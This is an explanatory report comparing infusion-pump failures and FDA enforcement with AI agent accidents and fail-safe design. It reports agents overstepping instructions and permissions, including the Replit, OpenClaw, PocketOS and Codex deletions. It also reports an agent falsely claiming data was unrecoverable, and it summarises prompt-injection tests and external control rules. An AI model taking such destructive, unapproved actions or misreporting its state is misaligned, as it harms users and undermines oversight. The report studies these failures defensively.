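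The FDA defines a fallback mode as one that begins when the device detects a fault. A reading error caused by lowering the patient's bed 20 cm would not trigger it, because every component would still be working. An independent measurement, such as the arm cuff hospitals already use from time to time to check the reading from the artery, might help. A controller could compare the two readings every few minutes and alert staff if they differed by more than, say, 10 mmHg. Cuffs are inaccurate enough that some of those alerts would be false alarms.

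## What did regulators and standards require, and did it help?

The FDA's closed-loop guidance is only advice, but the agency has also gone to court over ordinary infusion pumps. It made two manufacturers stop selling pumps and made one of them take back every unit in the country. These actions dealt with pumps that had known faults. It is much harder to show that the FDA's guidance and the international standards made later pumps safer.

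### Alaris

In August 1998 and October 1999, the FDA sent warning letters about violations of manufacturing rules to Alaris, the San Diego company that made the Signature Edition (SE) pump. The company failed to correct them when given the chance, according to an FDA press release attached to the VA alert. In February 2006, by which time Cardinal Health owned the company, inspectors again found significant violations. FDA laboratories then confirmed the key bounce fault, and the agency obtained a court warrant. On August 25, eight years after the first letter, US marshals seized pumps worth about $1.8 million at the factory.

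The FDA did not remove the pumps already in hospitals. Its *Safety Information about the Alaris Signature Edition Gold Infusion Pump Seizure* explains that removing them could have caused a shortage in hospitals that relied on this model. The agency admitted that leaving them in place was "not ideal" and let each hospital decide whether to keep using them.

In February 2007, Cardinal Health announced a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce. The company had to stop making and selling the SE until it corrected the violations, and to submit a plan for fixing the pumps in use. FDA investigators then found similar violations in another of its pump lines. *Cardinal Health 303, Inc. Signs Amended Consent Decree With FDA* (Kram, 2009) reports that, among other things, the company had been late to report a dangerous malfunction. An amended decree in 2009 covered all of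 the company's infusion pumps and required annual outside audits for at least four years. Violations could cost up to $15 million a year. In January 2010 CareFusion, which Cardinal Health had spun off, announced that it could sell the SE again.

The decree also covered a newer pump, the Alaris System, which BD acquired with CareFusion in 2015. Its later history is public because the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, investigated BD and published its findings in *In the Matter of Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2024). BD neither admitted nor denied the findings.

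To sell a pump like this in the United States, a manufacturer must get "510(k) clearance" by showing the FDA that the pump is as safe and effective as one already on the market. A significant change requires a new clearance, and many small changes together can require one too. In 2016 BD's own experts concluded that years of software changes had made a new clearance necessary. BD began an application but found that it lacked records of how the software had changed. It applied instead for clearance of some new features it wanted to sell. The FDA asked for the missing history, and BD withdrew the application in June 2018.

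The withdrawal also delayed repairs. The FDA's record lists "use error" as the cause of the low-battery alarm recall of November 2016, but the SEC found that BD's experts were already planning a software fix. The fix needed clearance, so BD included it in the application that it later withdrew. Hospitals did not get a corrected alarm until July 2021.

By August 2019 BD was tracking more than 200 software flaws. When it presented a repair plan to the FDA that October, it had classified 37 of the flaws as having the greatest potential for harm. BD wanted to keep selling the pump while technicians updated the two million pumps in hospitals over three and a half years, or more than 1,500 pumps a day. The FDA rejected the plan. It also refused to clear the most urgent fixes separately, because it knew of other safety problems.

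BD stopped shipping the pump, resumed in December without the FDA's agreement, and stopped again in January 2020. The FDA cleared an updated version in 2023, and BD agreed to pay a $175 million penalty for misleading investors, according to MedTech Dive. The amended decree was still in force in December 2024, almost 18 years after the original.

### Colleague

The FDA began dealing with problems in Baxter's Colleague pump in 1999. It seized pumps in October 2005, and a consent decree in June 2006 ended US sales and required Baxter to fix the pumps already in hospitals. The FDA's *Questions and Answers About the Baxter Colleague Recall, Refund, and Replacement Action* lists seven Class I recalls of the pump between 2005 and 2009. Failing batteries were among the causes, as were faults in the hardware and the software. The agency counted 14 Class I recalls for all infusion pumps in the same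 years, so the Colleague accounted for half of them if both counts used the same method.

In April 2010 Baxter proposed another round of repairs, to start in May 2012 and finish in 2013. The FDA responded by ordering it to recall and destroy every Colleague pump in the United States, perhaps 200,000 of them. The final order, FDA (2010), gave Baxter until July 2012 to provide refunds or replacements. Refunds fell with the pump's age at the date of the decree, so the four years of failed repairs that followed did not reduce them. A hospital that paid $5,000 for a pump a year before the decree would get $4,000.

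Hospitals could therefore keep using the pumps for two more years. The FDA chose this period after asking hospitals how quickly they could switch and considering how quickly other manufacturers could meet the demand. It told hospitals to plan for pump failures in the meantime. During a high-risk infusion, for example, one person might stay with the patient while another fetched a working pump. If extra fluid could harm the patient, staff might clamp and disconnect the tubing before looking for a replacement.

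Baxter set aside $400 million to $600 million for the recall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA orders Baxter International to recall and destroy faulty hospital pumps*. The pump had brought in $170 million in its last full year on the market. In *It's Not A Section 518 Mandatory Recall, But The Baxter Infusion Pump*, the lawyer Shapiro (2010) puts the cost at $2,000 to $3,000 per pump and explains that the FDA ordered the recall under the 2006 decree, which let it do so at Baxter's expense.

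### Why repairs kept failing

Baxter's chief executive, Robert Parkinson, told shareholders that the improvements the FDA wanted were "close to impossible" without fundamentally redesigning the pump. He had an interest in saying so, since Baxter was offering hospitals a newer model as a replacement. But his claim fits Shapiro's account of several rounds of upgrades with unsatisfactory results. If the underlying design is weak, each repair may fix one fault without removing the cause of the next.

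BD could write a fix for the Alaris battery alarm but could not document the rest of the software well enough to get the fix cleared. Each further change without a proper record would have made the next application harder, and so more tempting to postpone.

Regulators have good reason to require clearance for changes, because a repair can introduce a new fault, as one did on the Ivenix. In this case, though, hospitals spent years using software with a known fault even though a fix existed. The FDA could have cleared urgent fixes first and reviewed the rest later, which would have helped patients sooner, but BD had already shown how easily a company can put off the full review.

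Both companies also knew that hospitals could not suddenly stop using their pumps, which made an immediate ban unlikely. The SEC found that the unit responsible for the Alaris pump had a history of avoiding contact with the FDA. The pump contributed about 10 percent of BD's profits.

### The 2010 initiative and the 2014 guidance

A week before the first Colleague order, the FDA launched its Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative. In the white paper announcing it, the FDA conceded that responding to failures case by case "has not been adequate". It planned to ask more of manufacturers, help them improve their designs (partly through its software research), and inform users about the risks.

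The FDA's most important promise was a binding regulation. When it published its draft guidance, it said it would take steps in the coming months to turn the guidance into rules for both new and existing pumps. The final version, announced in December 2014, adopted most of the commenters' recommendations but was not binding (FDA, 2014). It also applies mainly when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new or modified pump, so a company that delayed its application, as BD did with Alaris, could also delay following most of the guidance.

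Manufacturers still have some reason to follow the guidance, because the FDA decides which pumps to clear. The agency expects most changes to a pump to need a new application. It can also inspect the factory before deciding and withhold clearance if it finds violations.

One passage in the FDA guidance deals with safety mechanisms that cause harm themselves. It asks manufacturers to consider four ways this can happen. For an occlusion alarm that also stops the motor, they would be:

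- The tube is blocked, but the pump doesn't stop.
- The pump stops when nothing is blocked, and a patient loses norepinephrine.
- The pump stops too late, for example an hour after the blockage at a very low flow rate.
- The pump stays off too long, because the nurse clears the tube and forgets to restart it.

A manufacturer that works through this list can't assume that stopping the pump is safe. The guidance leaves the manufacturer to decide what the pump should do instead.

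### How an assurance case works

The FDA recommended that manufacturers present their safety evidence as an assurance case, which pairs each claim about the pump with evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The fragment below is invented, and its last row is what a critical reviewer might write.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | If the motor runs at the wrong speed, no patient suffers serious harm. |
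| Argument | A second processor detects the error and stops the motor within a second. An alarm brings a nurse, who replaces the pump within five minutes. |
| Evidence | Engineers forced the motor to run at the wrong speed 200 times. Each time, the pump stopped within 0.8 seconds and sounded the alarm. |
| Gap | The tests show that the pump stops, but not that stopping is safe. After five minutes, a patient on norepinephrine has only about a quarter of the drug left. There is also no evidence that nurses replace pumps that quickly. |

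Without the written argument, 200 successful tests might look like proof of safety. The manufacturer could close the gap by limiting the claim to drugs that patients can safely go without for five minutes, or by adding a second pump that takes over automatically and testing that instead.

The FDA asks for a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete. It also suggests that manufacturers trace every hazard to at least one safeguard they have tested in the final design. Its reviewers compare the arguments with reports from pumps already in use. For the fragment above, they could cite the study in which about 3 percent of pump alarms went unanswered for more than four minutes.

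The FDA tried out assurance cases on 30 applications between April 2010 and August 2012. According to the FDA, manufacturers took longer to answer its questions, but the agency cleared more pumps and fewer companies withdrew their applications. The agency's review time did not change significantly. These results don't show whether the pumps were safer, and a clearly organized case could also help a mediocre pump get through review.

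Manufacturers and the FDA disagreed about how much work a safety assurance case takes. FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014) estimates 112 hours per case. One commenter estimated 560 hours for an experienced team, or 10 hours for each of 56 hazards. Another asked manufacturers, whose answers averaged 12.83 person-months. At 160 hours a month, that is about 2,050 hours, 18 times the FDA's figure.

The FDA kept its estimate, partly because companies were already required to do much of the work, such as identifying hazards. Writing up a thorough hazard analysis may well take only a few weeks. If some companies needed a year, they may not have been doing the required work properly, which would be a reason to ask for assurance cases.

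A common criticism is that people who set out to argue that a product is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose book the FDA guidance cites on harmful safety mechanisms, has made this criticism. In the best-known example, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway. A manufacturer can reduce this risk by having someone other than the safety case's author look for gaps in it.

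### What the standards leave open

Manufacturers also follow international standards. These are largely voluntary in the United States, but following them makes clearance easier. Four of these standards matter most for infusion pumps.

| Standard | What it requires | What it leaves to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 (2019), risk management | Identify hazards, estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, reduce the risks, and keep checking after the product is on sale | How much risk is acceptable |
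| IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015), software | Document the requirements, design, tests and changes, with stricter rules for software that could cause serious injury or death | What the software should do after a fault |
| IEC 60601-1-8 (2006, amended 2012 and 2020), alarms | Rank alarms by how serious the harm could be and how soon it could happen | Judging the harm for the drugs its pump may deliver |
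| IEC 60601-2-24 (2012), infusion pumps | Test flow accuracy, how quickly the pump detects a blockage, and how much fluid rushes in afterwards; protect against over-infusion | Whether a particular patient is safer with the pump stopped or running |

ISO 14971 lets each manufacturer set its own threshold for acceptable risk, so a company and a regulator can disagree about the same faults. BD judged the Alaris pump safe to use despite its software flaws, but the FDA did not accept how BD had assessed the risk. The standard also ranks safeguards, with safer design first, protective features second, and warnings and training last. By that ranking, telling nurses to count a keypad's beeps is one of the weakest safeguards and is acceptable, at best, only until a repair is ready.

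When manufacturers classify software by the harm it could do, IEC 62304 requires them to assume that the software will fail. A safeguard outside the software can justify a less strict class. A separate circuit that cuts power to the motor might qualify on a pump used only for opioids, but on a pump used for norepinephrine it could itself cause serious harm by stopping the drug.

The alarm standard requires high priority for an alarm if ignoring it could lead to a patient's death within minutes. In August 2019 the FDA told BD that the Alaris end-of-infusion alarm should have high rather than medium priority, because a slow response could kill a patient on a critical drug.

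None of the four standards lists drugs for which a faulty pump should keep running. A general rule would be hard to write because the safer response depends on the drug. But a standard could require manufacturers to publish what their pump does after each type of fault and which drugs that response suits. Hospitals could then compare pumps before buying them.

On February 2, 2026, the FDA replaced most of its quality regulation for medical device companies with ISO 13485 (2016), an international standard for quality management. Inspectors can now see internal audits and management reviews that companies could previously withhold. This might expose a backlog of faults like BD's sooner, if the company's audits mention it. The new regulation has been in force for less than a year, which is too short a time to judge its effect. Like the old one, it governs how a company designs and makes a pump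 but doesn't specify what the pump should do after a fault.

### Did patients become safer?

The FDA wrote the 2014 guidance to reduce recalls and adverse events, but neither has clearly fallen. General-purpose pumps alone have had about nine Class I recalls a year since 2021, and the number of incident reports has varied too much to show a trend.

But these are poor measures of success, because a regulator that looks harder finds more faults. The guidance also states that a fail-safe feature does not excuse manufacturers from reporting malfunctions, so a pump that detects a fault and protects the patient can still add to the total.

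The best evidence that regulation worked is the removal of the Colleague pump from the US market. It had seven Class I recalls in five years, and another round of repairs might not have made it safe. The FDA also found the alarm priority problem in the Alaris pump and refused to let BD keep selling the pump with its other flaws. From November 2011, the agency inspected all 20 registered infusion pump manufacturers. It reports that inspection results improved but gives no figures.

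There is also evidence that companies now catch some faults before anyone is hurt. For example, ICU Medical found the missing maximum-dose alert on its Plum Duo through its own testing. The pumps were already in use, so the testing detected the fault but did not prevent its release.

The evidence on prevention is less encouraging. The Ivenix and the Plum Duo both came onto the market after the 2014 guidance, and both had faults that froze the screen. Typing a rate as "0010" could freeze the Ivenix, and hospitals received pumps with this fault even though it is easy to test for. This evidence is somewhat unfair to the reforms, because recall records leave out faults that an assurance case exposed before release, and nobody outside the companies knows how many there were.

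Enforcement probably protected patients from some dangerous pumps, though it took years. The guidance and standards probably helped manufacturers find and document faults, but there is no good evidence that they reduced the number of patients harmed.

BD eventually linked 24 serious injuries and no deaths to two faults in its Alaris infusion pumps: a low-battery alarm that didn't sound and an error code that interrupted or delayed infusions. According to the SEC, hospitals used the pumps for about 2.7 billion infusions over the same period, or about 110 million for each reported serious injury. Many injuries probably went unreported, but even a hundred times as many would be only about one per million infusions.

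BD could therefore estimate the number of infusions, which the FDA's public data don't include. If the FDA collected such figures from every manufacturer along with the injury reports, it could compare injury rates before and after a software update, or between pumps it cleared before and after the 2014 guidance.

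## In what ways do AI agents resemble dosing pumps?

Some accidents with AI agents closely resemble pump failures. Agents have acted on misread input, reported their own condition wrongly, and kept running when the user couldn't stop them. The comparison is weaker for limits and alarms, because an agent can take many more kinds of action than a pump, often within seconds. People can also reverse many of an agent's mistakes, but they can't take back a drug once a pump has delivered it.

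Reports of agent accidents, like reports of pump failures, can show how things go wrong but not how often. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents did damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it has a reason to look for such cases. The number also means little unless readers know how many tasks agents completed safely.

### Three accidents

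In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language descriptions. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) recounts what happened from his posts. Lemkin told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted his live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then told him that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data, but it worked when he tried it. He later attempted another freeze on changes, and the agent broke that one too.

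Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Lemkin concluded that users had no way to enforce a freeze. His freeze order was only text the agent was supposed to follow, and nothing outside the agent blocked the deletion.

Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, lost hundreds of emails in February 2026 to OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email and calendars. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue then gave it her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to".

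An AI model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task fills that space, the agent's software replaces earlier text with a shorter version, a step called compaction. Yue's real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and by her account her instruction was lost as a result. The agent started deleting emails, and she could not stop it from her phone. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes her as saying she had to run to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb". There she shut down the agent's processes by hand. The lost instruction may not be the whole explanation, because Yue had earlier removed instructions that told the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed one.

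The third accident hit PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, in April 2026. Its coding agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. While working in a test environment, the agent found that its login details did not match. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the startup's cloud provider, without asking first. That volume held the live data and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

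TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data. Its access tokens, which work like digital keys, let an agent in the test environment reach the live one. PocketOS eventually got the data back, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*, which warns that some details come from the chatbot's account.

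### Tests without an attacker

In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 55 ordinary requests that could lead them to guess dangerously. For example, a user might ask an agent to clean up a folder without mentioning that it contains the only copy of something important. A careful agent would look around first, do less, or ask. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the software Yue used, and had working tools in disposable environments, so the researchers could check what the agents had changed. Another AI model scored each outcome from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or less as unsafe.

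| Model | Developer | Unsafe outcomes in 55 tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 11 | 20% |
| GLM-5 | Z.AI | 16 | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 17 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 19 | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Alibaba | 19 | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 20 | 36% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Alibaba | 20 | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | MiniMax | 26 | 47% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Alibaba | 27 | 49% |
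| Kimi-K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 28 | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Alibaba | 33 | 60% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Z.AI | 34 | 62% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is real, but the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could easily be chance with so few tasks. Claude Opus 4.6, which ranked first, was also the scoring model. Li and colleagues chose it because its scores agreed best with people's in a small pilot, but it may still have scored its own mistakes too leniently.

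These shares don't predict how often agents go wrong in everyday use, because the researchers picked situations in which a mistake was likely. The models are also no longer the newest, but newer ones still make such errors, as users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 found in July 2026.

### Misread input

OpenAI investigated reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files while running in Codex, the company's coding agent. On many computers, "$HOME" stands for the folder that holds a user's personal files. The model tried to point it to a temporary folder, but made a mistake and deleted the real one, according to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team (quoted in Willison, 2026). The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his home folder this way before he stopped the process, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*.

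The closest match to a slipped decimal point is a command that Willison (2025) reproduces. In a command to delete three project folders, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mistakenly added "~/" to the end of the list. "~/" means the home folder, so the two extra characters wiped most of a user's Mac. The computer ran the command because it was valid, just as an Alaris pump accepted 44.8 mL/h as a valid rate. Docker, a software company, describes a variant in which the agent had earlier created a folder actually named "~". When the agent tried to remove that folder, the computer interpreted the name as the home folder.

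The PocketOS deletion is more like the fatal chemotherapy overdose in Edmonton, where the nurse entered the intended number. The agent deleted the volume it had chosen, but its plan was mistaken. OpenAI changed Codex in August so that it verifies what a command will delete, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). That should help when an agent misreads a folder name, but it may not help when the agent identifies the folder correctly and is mistaken about whether to delete it.

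### Wrong reports about itself

The Replit agent's claim that the data was gone resembles the Ivenix pump's false battery reading. Both could lead people into a second mistake. Hospitals might have thrown out good batteries, and Lemkin might have given up on data he could restore. He told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's statement.

Engineers can usually trace a pump's false reading to a cause, such as a wrong estimate of battery charge. An agent's explanation of an accident comes from the same model that caused it, and may be a guess even when it is fluent. After its accident, OpenClaw told Yue that it had saved a rule to get explicit approval before acting, and that the mistake wouldn't happen again. A saved rule may survive compaction better than an instruction in a conversation, but the model can still fail to follow it.

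Agent software often logs every command, which is an advantage over the many medical devices that don't record individual key presses. The user with the stray "~/" learned what had happened from the log.

### Stopping too late, and stopping halfway

All of these accidents would have done less damage if the agent had stopped sooner. In that respect the agents were like a pump delivering too much morphine. But an agent that stops halfway can also do harm. Suppose an agent is paying 200 invoices and halts after sending the 120th payment but before recording it. When someone restarts it, it may pay that invoice twice. None of the accidents above happened this way, perhaps because the press is less likely to report a double payment.

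Stopping an agent can also be hard. Yue, who shut down the processes on the computer, was like a nurse who closes the roller clamp because the pump's screen has frozen while its motor is still running. Agents often start a separate program to do the work, and a stop command can fail because that program may keep running after the agent halts. In a forum post titled *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user who had lost files asked OpenAI to make the Stop button end those programs as well. The CyberSec Guru, a blog, describes an agent that detected its own runaway deletion and tried to stop it, but the deletion ran for four minutes. The blog is the only source for this case, so its account deserves some caution.

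### Approvals that people stop reading

Many agents ask for permission before risky actions, much like a pump's soft limit. Nurses override more than 90 percent of soft-limit alerts, and people probably don't read an agent's requests more carefully. If an agent asks 200 times a day and one request in 5,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful one about every 25 days, after approving thousands of harmless ones.

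This is an inference from pumps, as none of the accident reports describes a user clicking through a warning. There is better evidence that people switch the protections off. According to Sottiaux, the GPT-5.6 deletions were most common when users gave Codex full access without a sandbox (a closed-off area that limits what a program can touch) or automatic review. Those users resemble nurses who bypass the drug library. OpenAI did not say how many people work in each mode, so its finding doesn't show how much the protections would have helped.

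### Where the comparison breaks down

A pump's only output is the flow of a drug, so a hospital can cap it with a number. No such number exists for an agent, because deleting 10,000 temporary files is routine while deleting one folder can be a disaster. According to Docker, the investor Nick Davidov gave Anthropic's Claude Cowork permission to remove temporary Office files from his wife's computer, and it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. The FDA could write 97 requirements for a painkiller pump, but Li and colleagues needed a separate scoring guide for each task.

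A pump with a blocked tube can only keep pushing or stop, but a blocked agent may also look for another way to finish its task. The PocketOS agent found and used a token that its owners hadn't realized would allow the deletion.

Agents are also less predictable than pumps. A computer can check every state of a pump's keypad, because the same key in the same state always has the same effect. An agent may respond differently to the same request, so developers have to estimate its error rate from trials. Thirty trials without an error are still compatible with an error rate of nearly 10 percent. Even this estimate assumes the real task resembles the trials, and Yue's real inbox didn't resemble her test inbox.

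Attackers make the estimate even less reliable. Pumps can have security flaws too, but an agent reads emails and web pages written by strangers, any of which may contain instructions. In a separate set of tests, Li and colleagues hid malicious instructions in such material. Qwen3.5-397B had unsafe outcomes in 0.6 percent of tasks with one style of wording, and in 24.9 percent when the wording presented the instruction as important. A fault rate of one in a thousand normal uses may be acceptable for a pump, but someone attacking an agent will look for the wording that triggers the fault every time.

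Alarms are much less useful when the damage takes seconds. A patient whose norepinephrine stops has perhaps a few minutes, and even then nurses sometimes respond too late. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes an unverified case in which an agent deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

In a well-designed pump, a second processor with its own sensor checks the motor. An agent often relies on a model to judge whether something has gone wrong, and this may be the agent's own model or a closely related one that misses the same errors. The checker can also cause the accident. In Shumer's case, a sub-agent assigned to review reportedly ran the deletion. Similarly, false blockage alarms on the Tandem Mobi did harm by stopping insulin that was flowing normally.

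The biggest difference in the agents' favor is that people can often undo an agent's mistakes. Doctors can treat some overdoses with an antidote, but they cannot return a patient to an earlier state the way people can restore lost files. Lemkin and PocketOS recovered their data. In November 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages and lost his syllabus and a year of lecture notes, but he restored them from Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

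Whether a deletion can be reversed depends on the backups, not on the agent. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* reports "hundreds of days" of lost production work and a postponed premiere. Backups can't undo some other actions, such as sending an email or leaking a password to a stranger.

### Should AI developers borrow from safety engineering?

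AI developers could borrow from Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer whose work the FDA's pump guidance cites. Her accident model, STAMP, attributes accidents to failures of control, not only to broken parts. A controller, whether a person or a program, acts on a model of the thing it controls. Accidents often happen when that model is wrong, as when a pump's software overestimates its battery's charge or an agent treats a live storage volume as safe to delete.

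STPA is the method for applying this idea. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and ask how each command could lead to a loss. They then look for the causes. A command can be unsafe in four ways, which match the four that the FDA asks pump makers to consider for safety mechanisms. The examples here are invented.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example with an agent |
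|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when needed | The agent never removes a former employee's access |
| It happens when it shouldn't | The agent deletes emails before the user approves |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes the old database before the copy is complete |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The agent updates the password on 25 of 40 servers, and the other 15 can no longer connect |

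The PocketOS accident is a good argument for this approach. A system in which a single command can destroy the data and its backups is dangerous with any model, and with a tired employee too, even if a better model might not have deleted the volume. AgentCanary provides some further support, because it shows effects that testing a model by itself would miss. When Li and colleagues ran the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in two agent programs, its overall score on tasks involving attacks was 59 out of 100 in one and 44 in the other. Part of the gap arose because the second program was stricter about how the model used tools, which left more tasks unfinished.

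STPA starts from the losses to be prevented, which are far fewer than the things an agent might do. It therefore doesn't require a list of every possible action, which nobody could write. A company might care most about permanently losing data, paying the wrong people and leaking customer records. It can then ask what prevents each one, whatever the agent does. This works less well for a general-purpose agent, whose developer can't know that a certain folder holds someone's only family photos, so whoever deploys the agent has to do some of the analysis.

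Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, raise a different problem. STAMP and STPA trace how harm could come about, but they don't estimate how much risk is left once the safeguards are in place. Karim and colleagues propose a formula that multiplies five factors, such as how often a threat occurs and how severe the result would be, and divides the product by the effectiveness of the safeguards:

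effectiveness = chance of catastrophe without the safeguards ÷ chance with them

For a simulated warehouse robot with corrupted sensor data, the effectiveness was 1.53 and the chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds was 51 percent, which implies about 77 percent without the safeguards. These numbers depend on the rates assumed in the simulation, and Karim and colleagues caution that their risk scores are only for comparison. A company can also act on an STPA analysis without calculating a probability, just as Crane could see without one that backups should be stored somewhere else.

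Safety engineers have mostly dealt with accidents, and attackers behave differently from failing parts, but extensions of their methods, such as STPA-SafeSec, also cover security. A safeguard outside the model works regardless of why the model gives a bad command. If the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete backups, a command to delete them will fail whether the model misread a name or followed a malicious email. An attacker can also target the safeguard, so it needs its own protection.

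The hardest objection to answer is that there is little proof that safety engineering made pumps safer. This is partly because researchers can't give patients faulty pumps and count the injuries. They can come much closer to that experiment with agents, by running the same thousand tasks with and without a safeguard, in disposable environments with no real files, and counting how often data is lost.

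## How can an AI agent be made to fail into a safe state?

An AI agent can fail safely only if someone decides in advance what condition it should leave things in. Halting at once can do harm because things are often not in that condition when the fault occurs.

Suppose a company has bought a competitor and wants all its customers in one database. An AI agent moves 10,000 customer records from the old database to the new one in batches of 100. For each batch, it copies the records, compares the copies with the originals, and then deletes the originals. At midnight a billing program charges every customer in each database, so it double-charges anyone who is in both.

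| When the agent halts | Where the 100 customers are | What happens at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Before copying | All in the old database | Everyone pays once |
| After copying 60 | 60 in both, 40 in the old one | 60 pay twice |
| After copying and checking all 100 | All in both | 100 pay twice |
| After deleting 25 originals | 25 in the new one, 75 in both | 75 pay twice |
| After deleting all 100 originals | All in the new one | Everyone pays once |

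Halting between batches is harmless, but halting during one leaves up to 100 customers half-moved. Staff have 15 hours to fix this if the halt comes at 9 a.m., but only five minutes if it comes at 11:55 p.m., when stopping can itself cause harm, as it can with a norepinephrine infusion.

Robot designers face the same problem. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, argues that no single response is safe for every robot, because stopping immediately can be hazardous when a robot is balancing or bearing a load. It suggests a "minimum-risk transition" that depends on the task. For example, a robot carrying a heavy box might lower it to the floor before stopping. The survey did not test these claims.

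### The safe state for each fault

In the database example, the safe state is that every customer is in exactly one database with the right details, and no new batch starts. The company can reach this state by removing the copies or by deleting the remaining originals. Removing the copies is the better default while all the originals still exist. Once the agent has started deleting originals, deleting the rest is simpler, provided the copies passed the check.

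After a fault, the agent may be unable to finish or reverse its current batch of changes, so the company needs a cleanup program that can do so from a log. This program can be ordinary software with no AI model. The agent's software has to log each step before taking it, because otherwise a crash could leave an unrecorded change.

| Fault | What an immediate halt leaves | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
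| Lost connection: the link drops before the new database confirms the copies | Up to 100 customers in both databases, with the number unknown | The cleanup program finds out which copies arrived and removes them. No new batch starts until the link is stable. |
| Unclear instruction: the agent was told to skip "inactive" customers, and 12 of those it has copied might qualify | 100 in both | The copies are gone, the originals remain, and the agent has asked what "inactive" means. |
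| Failed check: three copies have the wrong bank details | 100 in both, three of them with errors | The copies are gone, the originals remain, and no new batch starts until someone finds the cause. |
| Unresponsive model: the model stops answering after deleting 25 originals | 75 in both | The cleanup program has deleted the other 75 originals and cancelled the agent's access. |
| Missing supervisor: the person who must approve deletions doesn't reply | 100 in both | The copies are gone before midnight, and the agent can only read. |

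If the connection stays down until midnight, the cleanup program can't remove the copies and needs another way to prevent harm, such as making the billing program skip that batch.

The company could also redesign the job so that halting does less damage. If the billing program ignored copies marked "pending", the agent could copy and check a whole batch without anyone being charged twice. Two quick commands would then activate the copies and deactivate the originals. The agent could still halt between those commands, but the dangerous interval would last a fraction of a second instead of most of the batch.

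### Limits enforced outside the model

The old database could reject any deletion of a record that has no checked copy in the new one, and any batch of more than 100 deletions. If the agent misread its instructions and tried to delete everything, the command would fail. This works like a pump's hard limit, and it is possible because the job is narrow enough to cap with a number.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) tested rules that software around the model enforces. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when a robot agent is about to pour a liquid, one rule checks whether the target is on a list of things that are allowed to get wet, and stops the task if it isn't.

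Without the rules, the robot agent carried out between 15 and 79 percent of the dangerous tasks in nine hazard categories, such as fire and breakage, and none in a tenth. With the rules, it carried out no dangerous tasks. Its success on harmless tasks fell slightly, from 58.6 to 54.3 percent.

That is close to a best case, because the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, they caught about 71 percent of the robot hazards and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

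For programming agents, the paper reports that the rules stopped over 90 percent of unsafe code, but its table shows that they flagged 333 of the 422 attempts to run code, or 79 percent. The higher figure apparently leaves out 58 attempts, in two categories, in which the code did not contain the requested flaw. A person then decided whether each flagged program could run. In the tests, the researchers did this themselves, and they probably paid more attention than a busy user would.

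An outside limit can fail in several ways:

- The response can be wrong. A rule that stops the agent when a check fails would leave 100 customers in both databases. AgentSpec also lets a rule trigger a chosen action, which could be to start the cleanup program.
- The agent may have another route. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) points out that if an agent deletes emails through a general command line, a check on tool calls can flag the unapproved command but not the emails it deleted.
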